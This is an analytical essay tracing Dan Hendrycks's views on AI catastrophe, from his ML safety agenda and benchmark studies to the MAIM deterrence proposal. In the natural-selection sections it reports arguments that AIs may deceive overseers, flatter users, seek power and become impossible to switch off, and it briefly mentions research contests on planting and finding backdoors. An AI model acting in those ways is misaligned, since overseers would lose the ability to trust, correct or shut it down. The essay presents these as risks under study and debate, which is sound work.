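# Dan Hendrycks on AI catastrophe, 2022 to 2025: from machine-learning safety research to deterrence between states

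## The starting point: AI catastrophe as a problem for machine-learning research

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. He and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, the year Hendrycks completed his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers already knew him for the GELU (2016) and MMLU (2020). The GELU is an activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each unit of a neural network passes on its signal. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that became a standard test of language models. By his own account, he worked on general AI capabilities only for the week that produced the GELU, to earn the freedom to work on safety. He also advises Elon Musk's company xAI on safety and, since November 2024, the data company Scale AI, each for a one-dollar salary.

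Hendrycks's public position on AI catastrophe changed a great deal in three years. In 2022 he wrote mainly for other researchers, about dangers they could measure and reduce. In 2023 he put the probability of catastrophe above 80% and blamed competition. In 2025 he, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's then chief executive Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

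Catastrophic risk, in this debate, is the risk of harm on the scale of a whole society. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the part of it that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. People often quote one without saying which disaster they mean, by when, and under what conditions, so two figures may be estimates of different things.

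### Four problems for the field

Hendrycks set out his first full agenda as a doctoral student, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper defined machine-learning (ML) safety as ML research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. It divided the work into four areas and proposed concrete tasks in each.

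Robustness means withstanding hazards. Even a stop sign can be hard to recognise, because it may be tilted, hidden behind branches, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer. One task was to simulate such extreme events and stress-test systems until they break. Monitoring means noticing hazards, including those inside the model. An attacker can poison training data so that a model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears. The paper proposed a continuing contest in which researchers both plant such backdoors and hunt for them.

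Alignment, the third area, means giving systems objectives that represent human values and getting them to pursue those objectives safely. In practice designers use proxies for these values, and proxies have loopholes. An agent in a boat-racing game, for example, got a high score by driving the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. The task here was to attack a learned objective to find its loopholes before a stronger system does. Systemic safety covers the surroundings in which people use AI. One example is a forecasting tool for political leaders, which researchers could test by checking whether it predicts pivotal historical events from earlier data.

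The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Dario Amodei and colleagues, had concentrated on accidents. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two agendas and describes the 2021 list as broader because it includes questions about monitoring and systemic effects.

The 2021 paper barely mentions extinction, and this was deliberate. In the fifth post of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The calm tone of the early work is therefore weak evidence of how likely Hendrycks thought a catastrophe was.

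### Borrowing from safety engineering

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took up existential risk openly. Their complaint was that much AI safety work aimed to reduce it but had no settled way of analysing it, while engineers in other dangerous industries had developed one over decades. In hazard analysis, a hazard is a source of danger, exposure is the extent to which people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. The paper combines them:

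Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A chemical plant can reduce hazards by switching to milder chemicals, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. Of the four research areas, alignment reduces the hazards that a model itself poses, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety addresses all three. A longer version of the equation divides by the ability to cope, which may be zero once humans have lost control of a strong AI. The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact, so the equation can't be used to calculate p(doom).

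The paper's one calculation concerns reliability, which it measures in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability *p* has *k* nines, where *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. If existential catastrophes struck at random at a constant rate, each extra nine would cut the probability of permanent failure tenfold and make civilisation last ten times as long on average. Hendrycks and Mazeika rightly call that assumption simplistic, since the failure rate of a technology whose abilities change every year is unlikely to stay constant. But the calculation explains why they wanted steady reductions in risk and did not expect a proof of safety.

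They listed eight speculative hazards. Four concern what AI may do to societies:

- weaponisation, where AI becomes a weapon or helps someone build one
- enfeeblement, where people hand over so much that they lose the know-how to govern themselves
- eroded epistemics, where disinformation and persuasive machines damage collective judgement
- value lock-in, where a powerful group makes its own values permanent

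The others arise in the systems themselves. An AI may over-optimise a faulty objective (proxy misspecification), develop abilities or goals its designers did not foresee (emergent functionality), deceive people because it works, or seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The paper describes existential risk from AI as "often thought low probability" and cites other people's estimates, which are in the single digits over the next century.

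### The rule about side effects

A researcher may improve a model's safety score by making the model more intelligent overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika called this a capabilities externality. Greater intelligence can prevent accidents, but it also makes misuse and loss of control more dangerous, so the net effect on safety is unclear. Their main example was training language models on human preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please them tends to become smarter. Research on truthfulness had a similar problem, because being truthful partly means being accurate.

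Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule was to measure a project's effect on both its safety goal and some indicator of general ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. Good safety research would improve the first and leave the second roughly unchanged. They answered the objection that some safety problems need more capable models by saying that many neglected problems did not, and that the rest of the field would advance capabilities anyway. Some research teams argued that their good motives obliged them to race ahead of less careful rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubted that anyone could reliably hold a large lead, and thought that extra resources might do more good in safety research.

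To make the rule usable, they wrote an "X-Risk Sheet", fifteen questions for researchers to answer about their own papers. One of their worked examples is Outlier Exposure, a 2019 method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich for improving anomaly detectors. These detectors flag inputs that are unlike a model's training data. The method trains a detector on a large and varied set of real outliers, which makes it much better at spotting kinds of anomaly that were not in its training data.

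They say the method directly reduces exposure because operators learn sooner of malicious use, of unexpected goals in a system, or of AIs colluding. Indirectly, it improves monitoring, incident reports and the study of near-misses. Asked for a scenario with many lives at stake, they imagine that weapons of mass harm become easy to obtain and a detector flags a rogue buyer in time. They also acknowledge that a totalitarian regime could use good detectors to entrench its rule, and that detection might speed up AI in general by improving active learning, in which a model picks out the examples most worth labelling. They still leave the box for general capabilities unticked because research on detection and active learning had so far had little contact.

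This is self-assessment, and each step from a better detector to an averted catastrophe is guesswork. Outsiders can, however, check the effect on general ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection against ImageNet accuracy and found that the two rise together in ordinary models, though some methods improve detection without raising accuracy.

### Firms, states and safety culture

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave different answers on the sheet for adversarial training, which exposes a model to worst-case inputs so that it learns to resist them. The method works, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and raises costs, so they ticked the box for competitive pressure. They noted that most image classifiers in real use are trained without it.

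The 2021 paper had already made this point about whole industries. Boeing built the 737 MAX with unsafe design choices to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI companies to face the same pressure, along with regulators who feared falling behind other countries. They also pointed to the Cold War, when misunderstandings between governments nearly caused a catastrophe even though nuclear weapons worked reliably. The 2022 paper added that a country with the most intelligent AI might gain a strategic advantage, which would make it hard for others to hold back. It also said that stealing a powerful system could be as simple as copying files.

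*Pragmatic AI Safety* made this broader view one of its three principles, alongside the working methods of ML research and the rule on externalities. Hendrycks and Woodside drew on the theory of complex systems, in which accidents come from many interacting factors and looking for a single root cause is misleading. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the Berkeley lab where Hendrycks was a student, credits him in *complex systems are hard to control* as an early proponent of this perspective. Hendrycks and Woodside most wanted to change safety culture, the attitudes of the people who build a system, and they wanted to reach researchers in China as well. The 2021 paper closes with a comparison to bridge building, where communities never ask for "safe bridges" because everyone assumes that bridges will be safe.

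So Hendrycks and Mazeika saw competition between firms and states as part of the problem from the start. The solutions they proposed were still mostly research projects, such as ML for cyberdefence, forecasting tools, and AI systems that cooperate better. They said policy could also help with weaponisation, but left it outside their scope.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Two years later Hendrycks's group applied the rule on externalities to the field's own benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), with Hendrycks as last-listed author, asked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The title is their word for passing off gains in capability as progress on safety.

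They took 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. From each model's results on twelve capability benchmarks, MMLU among them, they calculated one capabilities score, using the single dimension along which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. Some results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

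| Intended property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Supporting oversight of superhuman AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) | GCG | −28.4% |
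| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The choice of formula alone could determine whether a benchmark did. For calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, one common score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had 20.1%.

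The 2022 warnings about human preferences and truthfulness held up well, but the advice about human values held up less well. Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended modelling values instead of preferences to keep externalities small, and Hendrycks had led the work on ETHICS, a benchmark for that purpose. Scores on ETHICS tracked capability as closely as scores on TruthfulQA did. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowing what is ethical goes with general knowledge, while a tendency to behave ethically may not. They also warn against relying on that distinction without measuring it, which seems right given that the earlier intuition about values held up poorly when measured.

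A benchmark that correlates highly with capability across models can still show whether a technique helps if researchers hold the model fixed, though Ren and colleagues argue that researchers rarely keep to such norms once a score becomes popular. A benchmark with a strong negative correlation is still related to capability. The WMDP score, for example, is almost the inverse of capability, and its merit is that nobody can improve it just by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues tested only 26 models, so a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%, which makes the line between high and low rough. They did not test anomaly detection, the worked example of 2022.

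Later results suggest that such correlations depend heavily on which models are in the sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, the correlation between capability and a misalignment measure was −0.45 across the original 21 models and −0.16 once the panel had grown to 40. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety from one company to another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks, finds that capability benchmarks with the same label rank models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label do not. A word like "safety" may cover several separate properties, so this inconsistency need not mean the benchmarks are badly designed, but it does mean that no single score can represent all of those properties. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, bases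 its method most closely on the 2024 study.

### Technical work in 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks continued to build tests after he turned to deterrence between states. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, which CAIS and Scale AI made as a very hard test of reasoning across many disciplines. When the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* introduced the test in January 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. Scores have risen steeply since.

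He has also kept teaching. His 2024 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, covers accidents, misuse, and the erosion of safety standards through competition between developers or nation-states. An online course followed in 2026.

Humanity's Last Exam is slightly at odds with the 2022 rule because it measures capability. Ren and colleagues describe a benchmark as both an implicit competition for developers and a source of information for policymakers. The exam is useful to policymakers because it records how fast the models improved, but it also gave every laboratory a new score to beat.

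## Competition as the cause of catastrophe, and the estimate above 80%

In March 2023, Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that good safety research might not be enough. Even if some developers learned to build AI systems that reliably care about people, he argued, others would build less scrupulous systems, and these would win customers, money and eventually control. Competition had been in the background of his 2022 hazard list, but in this paper, which he wrote for the general public, he presented it as the main cause of catastrophe.

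Hendrycks begins with two invented stories. In the optimistic one, a careful laboratory called OpenMind discovers how to make human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody tries to compete, so the good intentions of its staff shape nearly every AI in the world. He thinks this highly improbable. In the other story, thousands of companies hand work to many different AIs. Managers check the output carefully at first, then less as months pass without a mistake, and later give the systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Firms that hold back lose business to their competitors, and control passes to the AIs without anyone deciding to give it up.

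### Natural selection without biology

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). These conditions don't require genes, and Hendrycks applies them to ideas and web browsers as well as animals.

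Hendrycks expects AIs to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things, and because a group of varied models usually makes better predictions than a single one. He expects retention because developers copy code, adapt old models and reuse training data, so even a model trained from scratch inherits a good deal from earlier ones. Fitness here means how widely an AI spreads, and it differs between AIs because customers adopt some products and drop others. These points are convincing, but they would be just as true of cars or textbooks, so the argument depends on which traits spread.

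Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it expands its own influence at humans' expense, whether or not it intends to. He says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. A good deal of ordinary software might meet this broad definition, so selfish AIs could become common without any being hostile. He sees greater danger when a highly intelligent system also pursues its own interests deliberately, because it can then anticipate attempts to stop it.

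Hendrycks gives several reasons why selfish AIs would spread. An AI that appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. An AI that gathers money and influence will be better at doing whatever its owner wants. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it does better whenever it can gain from an undetected crime. That advantage disappears if detection is likely and the penalties are heavy.

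Hendrycks gives the most persuasive reason in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), an essay for TIME magazine. He argues that people will discard AIs that are easy to turn off and come to depend on AIs that are not. After enough rounds of this selection, the remaining AIs will be the ones built into power grids and other services too important to interrupt. This can happen without any cunning by the AIs, as long as customers prefer not to disrupt their own business.

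Hendrycks compares three generations of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its makers had much less insight into its decisions. Large language models gained abilities that their developers had not expected, some of them dangerous. This history shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will also accept deception or power-seeking, which is the part of the argument that most needs support.

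Hendrycks also considers whether the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature might make AIs kind to people. He thinks they are unlikely to help and may backfire. Selfish people still need other people to get things done, but AIs might eventually not need humans at all. Kin selection, by which animals help relatives that carry the same genes, would give an AI more reason to help other AIs than to help us.

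Some well-known technologists would welcome such a succession. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, has said that humans will not remain "the crown of creation" and that this is fine. Hendrycks finds the view alarming and says it confuses evolution with progress. He adds that even if the goal is to spread through the cosmos, slowing down would forfeit at most a few colonised galaxies a year, which is trivial compared with the risk of ruining the whole future by rushing.

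### Which kind of AI would spread?

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes in a population. One standard form is:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here *z* is the trait, such as how selfish an AI is, and *w* is its fitness, or how many successors it leaves. A bar marks an average and Δ marks the change from one generation to the next. The covariance is positive if more selfish AIs leave more successors. The last term covers differences between an AI and its successors, including any that developers introduce by retraining a model to behave better. The equation holds for every population, so we can't learn from it whether the covariance is positive for AI, or whether developers' corrections would be strong enough to cancel it.

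The future share of selfish AIs depends heavily on whether selfishness helps an AI spread. Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that 1% of AIs are selfish, which is odds of 1 to 99. If selfishness helps an AI spread, the odds might grow by 10% each generation, reaching (1/99) × 1.1ᵗ after *t* generations. If users prefer unselfish AIs, the odds might shrink by 5% each generation.

| Generation | Selfish share if its odds grow 10% | Selfish share if its odds shrink 5% |
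|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 25 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 54% | 0.08% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.006% |

A modest advantage or disadvantage is enough to cause a takeover or near-extinction, respectively, so Hendrycks and his critics can agree on all three of Lewontin's conditions and still expect opposite outcomes.

The economist Tyler Cowen attacked the argument at this point. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asked why Hendrycks had built no formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics have many and the future of the world was supposedly at stake. He wanted any model to include two simple assumptions.

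Cowen argued first that people will, at least in the early days, copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He doubted that most of us want ruthless assistants, since we don't generally look for ruthless employees. Second, he argued that people can discipline an AI through a principal-agent contract, which ties the AI's reward to the result of the task it is given. Such contracts might work perfectly if AIs are indifferent to risk. If AIs dislike risk, they will do too little work, but still some, and if they do none, people will stop investing in them. Cowen also thought the paper's discussion of incentives relied on odd anecdotes, such as one about a dog that pushed children into the Seine so that it could rescue them.

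Hendrycks's examples support both sides. Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because users found the older browser slow, unreliable and insecure, which is the kind of selection Cowen describes. But in the TIME essay, social media platforms keep the recommendation algorithms that hold people's attention and drop the rest, and Hendrycks blames the result for massive harm to society. People chose those feeds freely, so an AI can please its users and still be bad for them. The March paper similarly argues that when developers train a model by rewarding answers that people believe to be true, the model can learn to flatter them once it knows more than they do.

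Contracts have a similar weakness. They work when the principal can observe the result, the agent cares about the reward, and someone can enforce the terms. Hendrycks worries most about systems that deceive their overseers and that nobody can switch off without losing too much. Such systems would undermine both observation and enforcement.

Both of Cowen's assumptions cover only an early period, and what happens afterwards matters a great deal. In the illustration above, if users hold the selfish type down for 50 generations and the advantage then flips to 10% in its favour, the selfish type reaches half the population about 75 generations later. Hendrycks thinks many generations of AI could pass in minutes, in which case the delay would matter little. But he needs to show that the flip would happen, and to build a formal model he would have had to specify when and why. Cowen's complaint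 about method seems right, because one can argue verbally for the direction of selection without estimating how strong it is or how likely people are to intervene.

The paper's remedies fall into three groups: giving AIs better objectives, building in internal constraints such as honesty, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. The institutions range from ordinary regulation to an "AI Leviathan", named after Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competitive struggle and the selection it drives. In the TIME essay he asks for regulation before anything goes wrong, and for government money to help safety research keep pace with capabilities research.

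### Races between companies and between armies

Three months later, Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside included the evolutionary argument in a wider account, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They divided the dangers by source and proposed remedies for each.

| Source of risk | What goes wrong | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to cause mass harm, for example with an engineered virus | Biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
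| AI race | Competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AIs |
| Organisational risks | A developer has an accident, or loses a model to a leak or theft | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | A system pursues a flawed goal, drifts from its goal, seeks power or deceives people | Research on keeping AIs under control |

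The race chapter treats competition between companies and between armies as the same problem, in which a choice that makes sense for each competitor is ruinous when all of them make it. Its commercial examples include the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank tended to explode in collisions. Ford calculated that a repair would cost $11 per car and sold the car without it.

Military competition has higher stakes. Leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction if they believe that holding back means a 99% chance of losing a war. Extinction is far worse for the world than one country's defeat, but people at war often see defeat as just as bad. If two rivals each take an independent 10% risk, the combined risk is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and neither has gained an advantage over the other.

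AI speeds up combat, and commanders who can't keep up hand it more decisions, which makes the competition harder to leave. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the possible result, a "flash war" between automated defence systems, to the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. The market soon recovered, but a flash war might kill millions before anyone understood how it had begun.

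A country can regulate all of its own companies but not a foreign army, so restraining the military race depends on international coordination. Coordination is difficult because each state would like its rivals to stop first, which is the same calculation that drives the race. Hendrycks later proposed deterrence as a different answer to this problem.

Hendrycks had already come to see states as the greater danger when TIME profiled him in September 2023. He called competitive pressures "the largest risk factor" but described the corporate laboratories as "potentially a bit of a distraction", because he expected militaries to recognise the value of AI and start an arms race. By then he was also advising xAI, although his own centre had warned in its newsletter that the new company would intensify the race. He argued that Musk's resources would make xAI a leading company anyway, so it was better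 to help make its systems safe. That is reasonable for one adviser, but it resembles an argument he had doubted in 2022, that research teams' good motives justified joining the race.

### What the figure measured

In May 2023 CAIS published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders signed it. It gave no probability, so people with very different estimates could agree to it.

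Hendrycks's own estimate was among the highest. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years before. The figure dates from no later than 4 April 2023, although some lists give December. Cowen cited it in his post, which another blogger's article, *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), discussed on that day in April.

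The 2021 research agenda was calm and barely mentioned extinction, but Hendrycks apparently already put the chance of disaster at about one in five. A rise from 20% to 80% is a sixteenfold increase in the odds, from 1:4 to 4:1. The evolutionary argument may explain why he became more worried, but it doesn't account for an increase of that size. Cowen, who offered to talk him down to 79%, asked how well validated a model should be before the director of a safety centre announces such a figure.

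TIME reported a different forecast. Hendrycks predicted that an international arms race in AI would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity. This is a conditional probability, which applies only if the race happens. The overall probability also depends on how likely the race is, and on the danger without one:

P(catastrophe) = P(race) × P(catastrophe if race) + P(no race) × P(catastrophe if no race)

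For example, if a race has a 50% chance of happening and the risk without one is 10%, the overall risk is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%, a little over half the 80% risk with a race.

The two published figures are also hard to reconcile. An overall probability is a weighted average of the risk with a race and the risk without one, so it can exceed 80% only if at least one of those does. If the risk with a race is exactly 80%, the risk without one would have to be higher, which makes no sense for someone who thinks racing is the main danger. Most likely, Hendrycks was speaking in round numbers and thought a race almost certain, had changed his mind since the spring, or meant "doom" to cover more than the mass death in TIME's wording.

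"Doom" is a loose term. In PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, it may mean a takeover by AI or social collapse after a cyberattack. Estimates can vary greatly depending on which outcome is meant. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period at 46%. Hendrycks gave no such breakdown of his figure. He came closest to giving a time limit when he told TIME that he would have to work for another 20 years at most, because by then AI would have either automated his job or killed him along with everyone else.

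*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* also objects to single figures because a high one doesn't show whether the person giving it thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe or thinks it can but won't. Hendrycks's forecast to TIME fits the second view, since he expected an arms race only if there was no strong international coordination. His pessimism was therefore partly a prediction about governments, which better policy could prove wrong.

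## How the threat of sabotage is meant to stop a race to superintelligence

Before he turned to deterrence between states, Hendrycks tried to make AI safer by working with companies and changing the law. He advised xAI from its founding in 2023, and later Scale AI. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, reports that he received $1 a year from xAI and $12 from Scale AI, with no equity in either.

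He also played a big part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for advanced AI, which his centre's advocacy arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored. Opponents, including the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li, thought it could stifle innovation. Critics also accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest because he had invested in Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing AI models, and they said the bill would oblige other companies to use such tools. He promised to sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

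At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2026, the moderator said Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several companies until hours earlier (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Hendrycks told the audience that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years.

### Why states, and why 2025

By the time Hendrycks published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in March 2025, he thought AI companies had little freedom to act differently. In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), he told the law scholar Kevin Frazier that competition largely determines what the companies do, and that they put most of their effort into raising money for more computing power. He thought public pressure might at best persuade them to spend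 another 1% of their budgets on safety. He advised campaigners to press governments instead, and expected most of the reduction in risk to come from how the United States, China and Russia deal with one another.

Hendrycks said that testing a chatbot for dangerous misuse takes about a week and that the safeguards are easy to add. Safety costs might rise with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and could make their developers liable for harm. These remarks concern the misuse of chatbots, not the race to superintelligence, so they don't necessarily mean he had softened his 2023 account of a race that erodes safety.

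Hendrycks gave Frazier two reasons for publishing when he did. The first was that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were improving quickly at software and science. He expected politicians to notice soon and wanted a strategy to be "lying around" when they did. The second was that China had nearly caught up. In 2024 some Americans had proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would extend its lead, build superintelligence and then tell other countries what to do. Hendrycks thought nobody could still count on a lead that large.

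In the same interview he put the chance of catastrophe at about 50-50, down from 80% "some years ago". He said there was now more of a strategy, but not how much of the change was due to it. He expected to learn much more within months.

### The argument for holding back

The case for deterrence runs as follows:

1. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control.
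2. If it keeps control, it can dominate its rivals.
3. If it loses control, it endangers every country, including its rivals.
4. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project either way, and they have the means to sabotage it.
5. The state expects this and holds back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which no nuclear state strikes first because it would be destroyed in return.

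The claim that a state could dominate its rivals depends partly on how fast AI could improve once it does AI research itself. Hendrycks asked Frazier to imagine a laboratory with 200 human researchers that suddenly has 100,000 AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person. They would supply the labour of 10 million people, 50,000 times what the laboratory had before. Progress would not speed up that much, because experiments also need computing power and time, but even a much smaller gain could turn a narrow lead into a very large one.

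Nuclear weapons might not protect states that fall behind in the race. A country under nuclear attack can still retaliate if enough of its missiles survive, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Hendrycks suggested that superintelligence might find submarines by making the oceans transparent, track mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that works. Any of these could leave a rival unable to retaliate. Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), a post introducing the paper on the forum LessWrong, concedes that getting around nuclear deterrence is "a high bar", but a government might still prefer not to wait to find out whether a rival can do it.

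We can write a rival's decision as an inequality. Let *r* be the probability that the project will produce superintelligence if nobody interferes, and *q* the probability that its builder then keeps control. *D* is the harm to the rival of being dominated, *E* is the harm to it if the builder loses control, and *C* is the cost of sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. If sabotage works reliably, it is worthwhile when:

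C < r × [q × D + (1 − q) × E]

If *D* and *E* are equally bad, *q* doesn't affect the decision. Suppose each is 100 and *C* is 10, in any unit of harm. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the project has more than a 10% chance of success, however easy or hard superintelligence is to control. This is an advantage of the argument, because Washington and Beijing don't have to agree about whether AI is likely to escape its makers' control. They must still believe that superintelligence is possible and that sabotage won't start a worse conflict, and critics of MAIM dispute both points.

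### From espionage to open conflict

An escalation ladder ranks hostile actions from mild to severe, so that each side can judge how far a conflict has gone. The lowest rung in "Superintelligence Strategy" is espionage against a rival's AI developers. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which a state spoils a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may blame bad luck. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that covertly sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment.

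The next rung is an open cyberattack on a data centre or the power plant that supplies it, followed by a physical attack on the same targets. The highest rung is broader hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the lower rungs to be enough, and want states to improve their cyberattacks so that missile strikes are unnecessary.

They also argue that a state can't protect its project well enough to escape the threat of sabotage. No defence can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be difficult to cool and even harder to expand, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of construction. Even a finished bunker would be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

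For MAIM to work, every state also has to know that the others are ready to act. A government that doesn't understand the escalation ladder might mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war, so the paper recommends that states spell out the steps in advance.

### What carries over from nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the two forms of deterrence and take most of their stabilising measures from the Cold War.

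| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | AI deterrence (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What states deter | A nuclear first strike | A bid for dominance through AI |
| The threatened response | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of the project |
| Mutual disarmament | Unstable | Unstable |
| Limits on defences | The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles | Understandings not to fortify data centres |
| Protection of civilians | Missile silos far from cities | Data centres far from cities |
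| Checks on rivals | Unarmed observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty | Inspections of AI projects |
| Keeping out reckless actors | Controls on fissile material | Controls on AI chips |

The limits on defences are the least intuitive of these. If one superpower could protect itself, it could threaten the other without fear, so both are safer if both stay vulnerable. Hendrycks therefore told Frazier that he didn't want American companies to try to make themselves fully secure against Chinese spies. He thought the attempt would take years, drive out foreign researchers the companies need, and make the standoff less stable.

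Distance from cities matters because the easiest way to stop a data centre may be to cut off its electricity. If the same power plant serves a city, the attack also harms civilians and gives their government more reason to retaliate.

Inspections are meant to separate bids for superintelligence from ordinary AI services, so that rivals have no reason to attack a data centre that only runs chatbots. But a human inspector might learn trade or military secrets. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI could instead read the code on site and report only whether the project complies. They call this idea speculative, but it is important to the plan because without some such check, states would have to rely on their spies to tell a harmless project from a dangerous one. States might also install shared off-switches so that they could halt a project together.

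Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the name largely as an allusion and that AI would not simply repeat nuclear history. He sees MAIM as another case of shared vulnerability. China could probably take down part of the American power grid, for instance, but expects the United States to do the same in return. The paper treats MAIM as an addition to nuclear deterrence rather than a replacement for it.

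Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state has to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeds, and so has to judge how close it is to success. Sabotage is also a much lighter penalty, because a state that loses a training run can try again. This makes the threat easier to believe but less frightening.

### A prediction and a recommendation

The paper presents MAIM as both a description and a recommendation. A heading calls MAIM "the default regime", and the summary says the world is already approaching such a condition. On this view, states need no treaty as long as they recognise their situation. But the paper warns that the standoff could break down without care, and it recommends measures to preserve it. The CAIS Action Fund describes the paper as "a call to action" in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*,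 and tells policymakers to put the strategy into effect.

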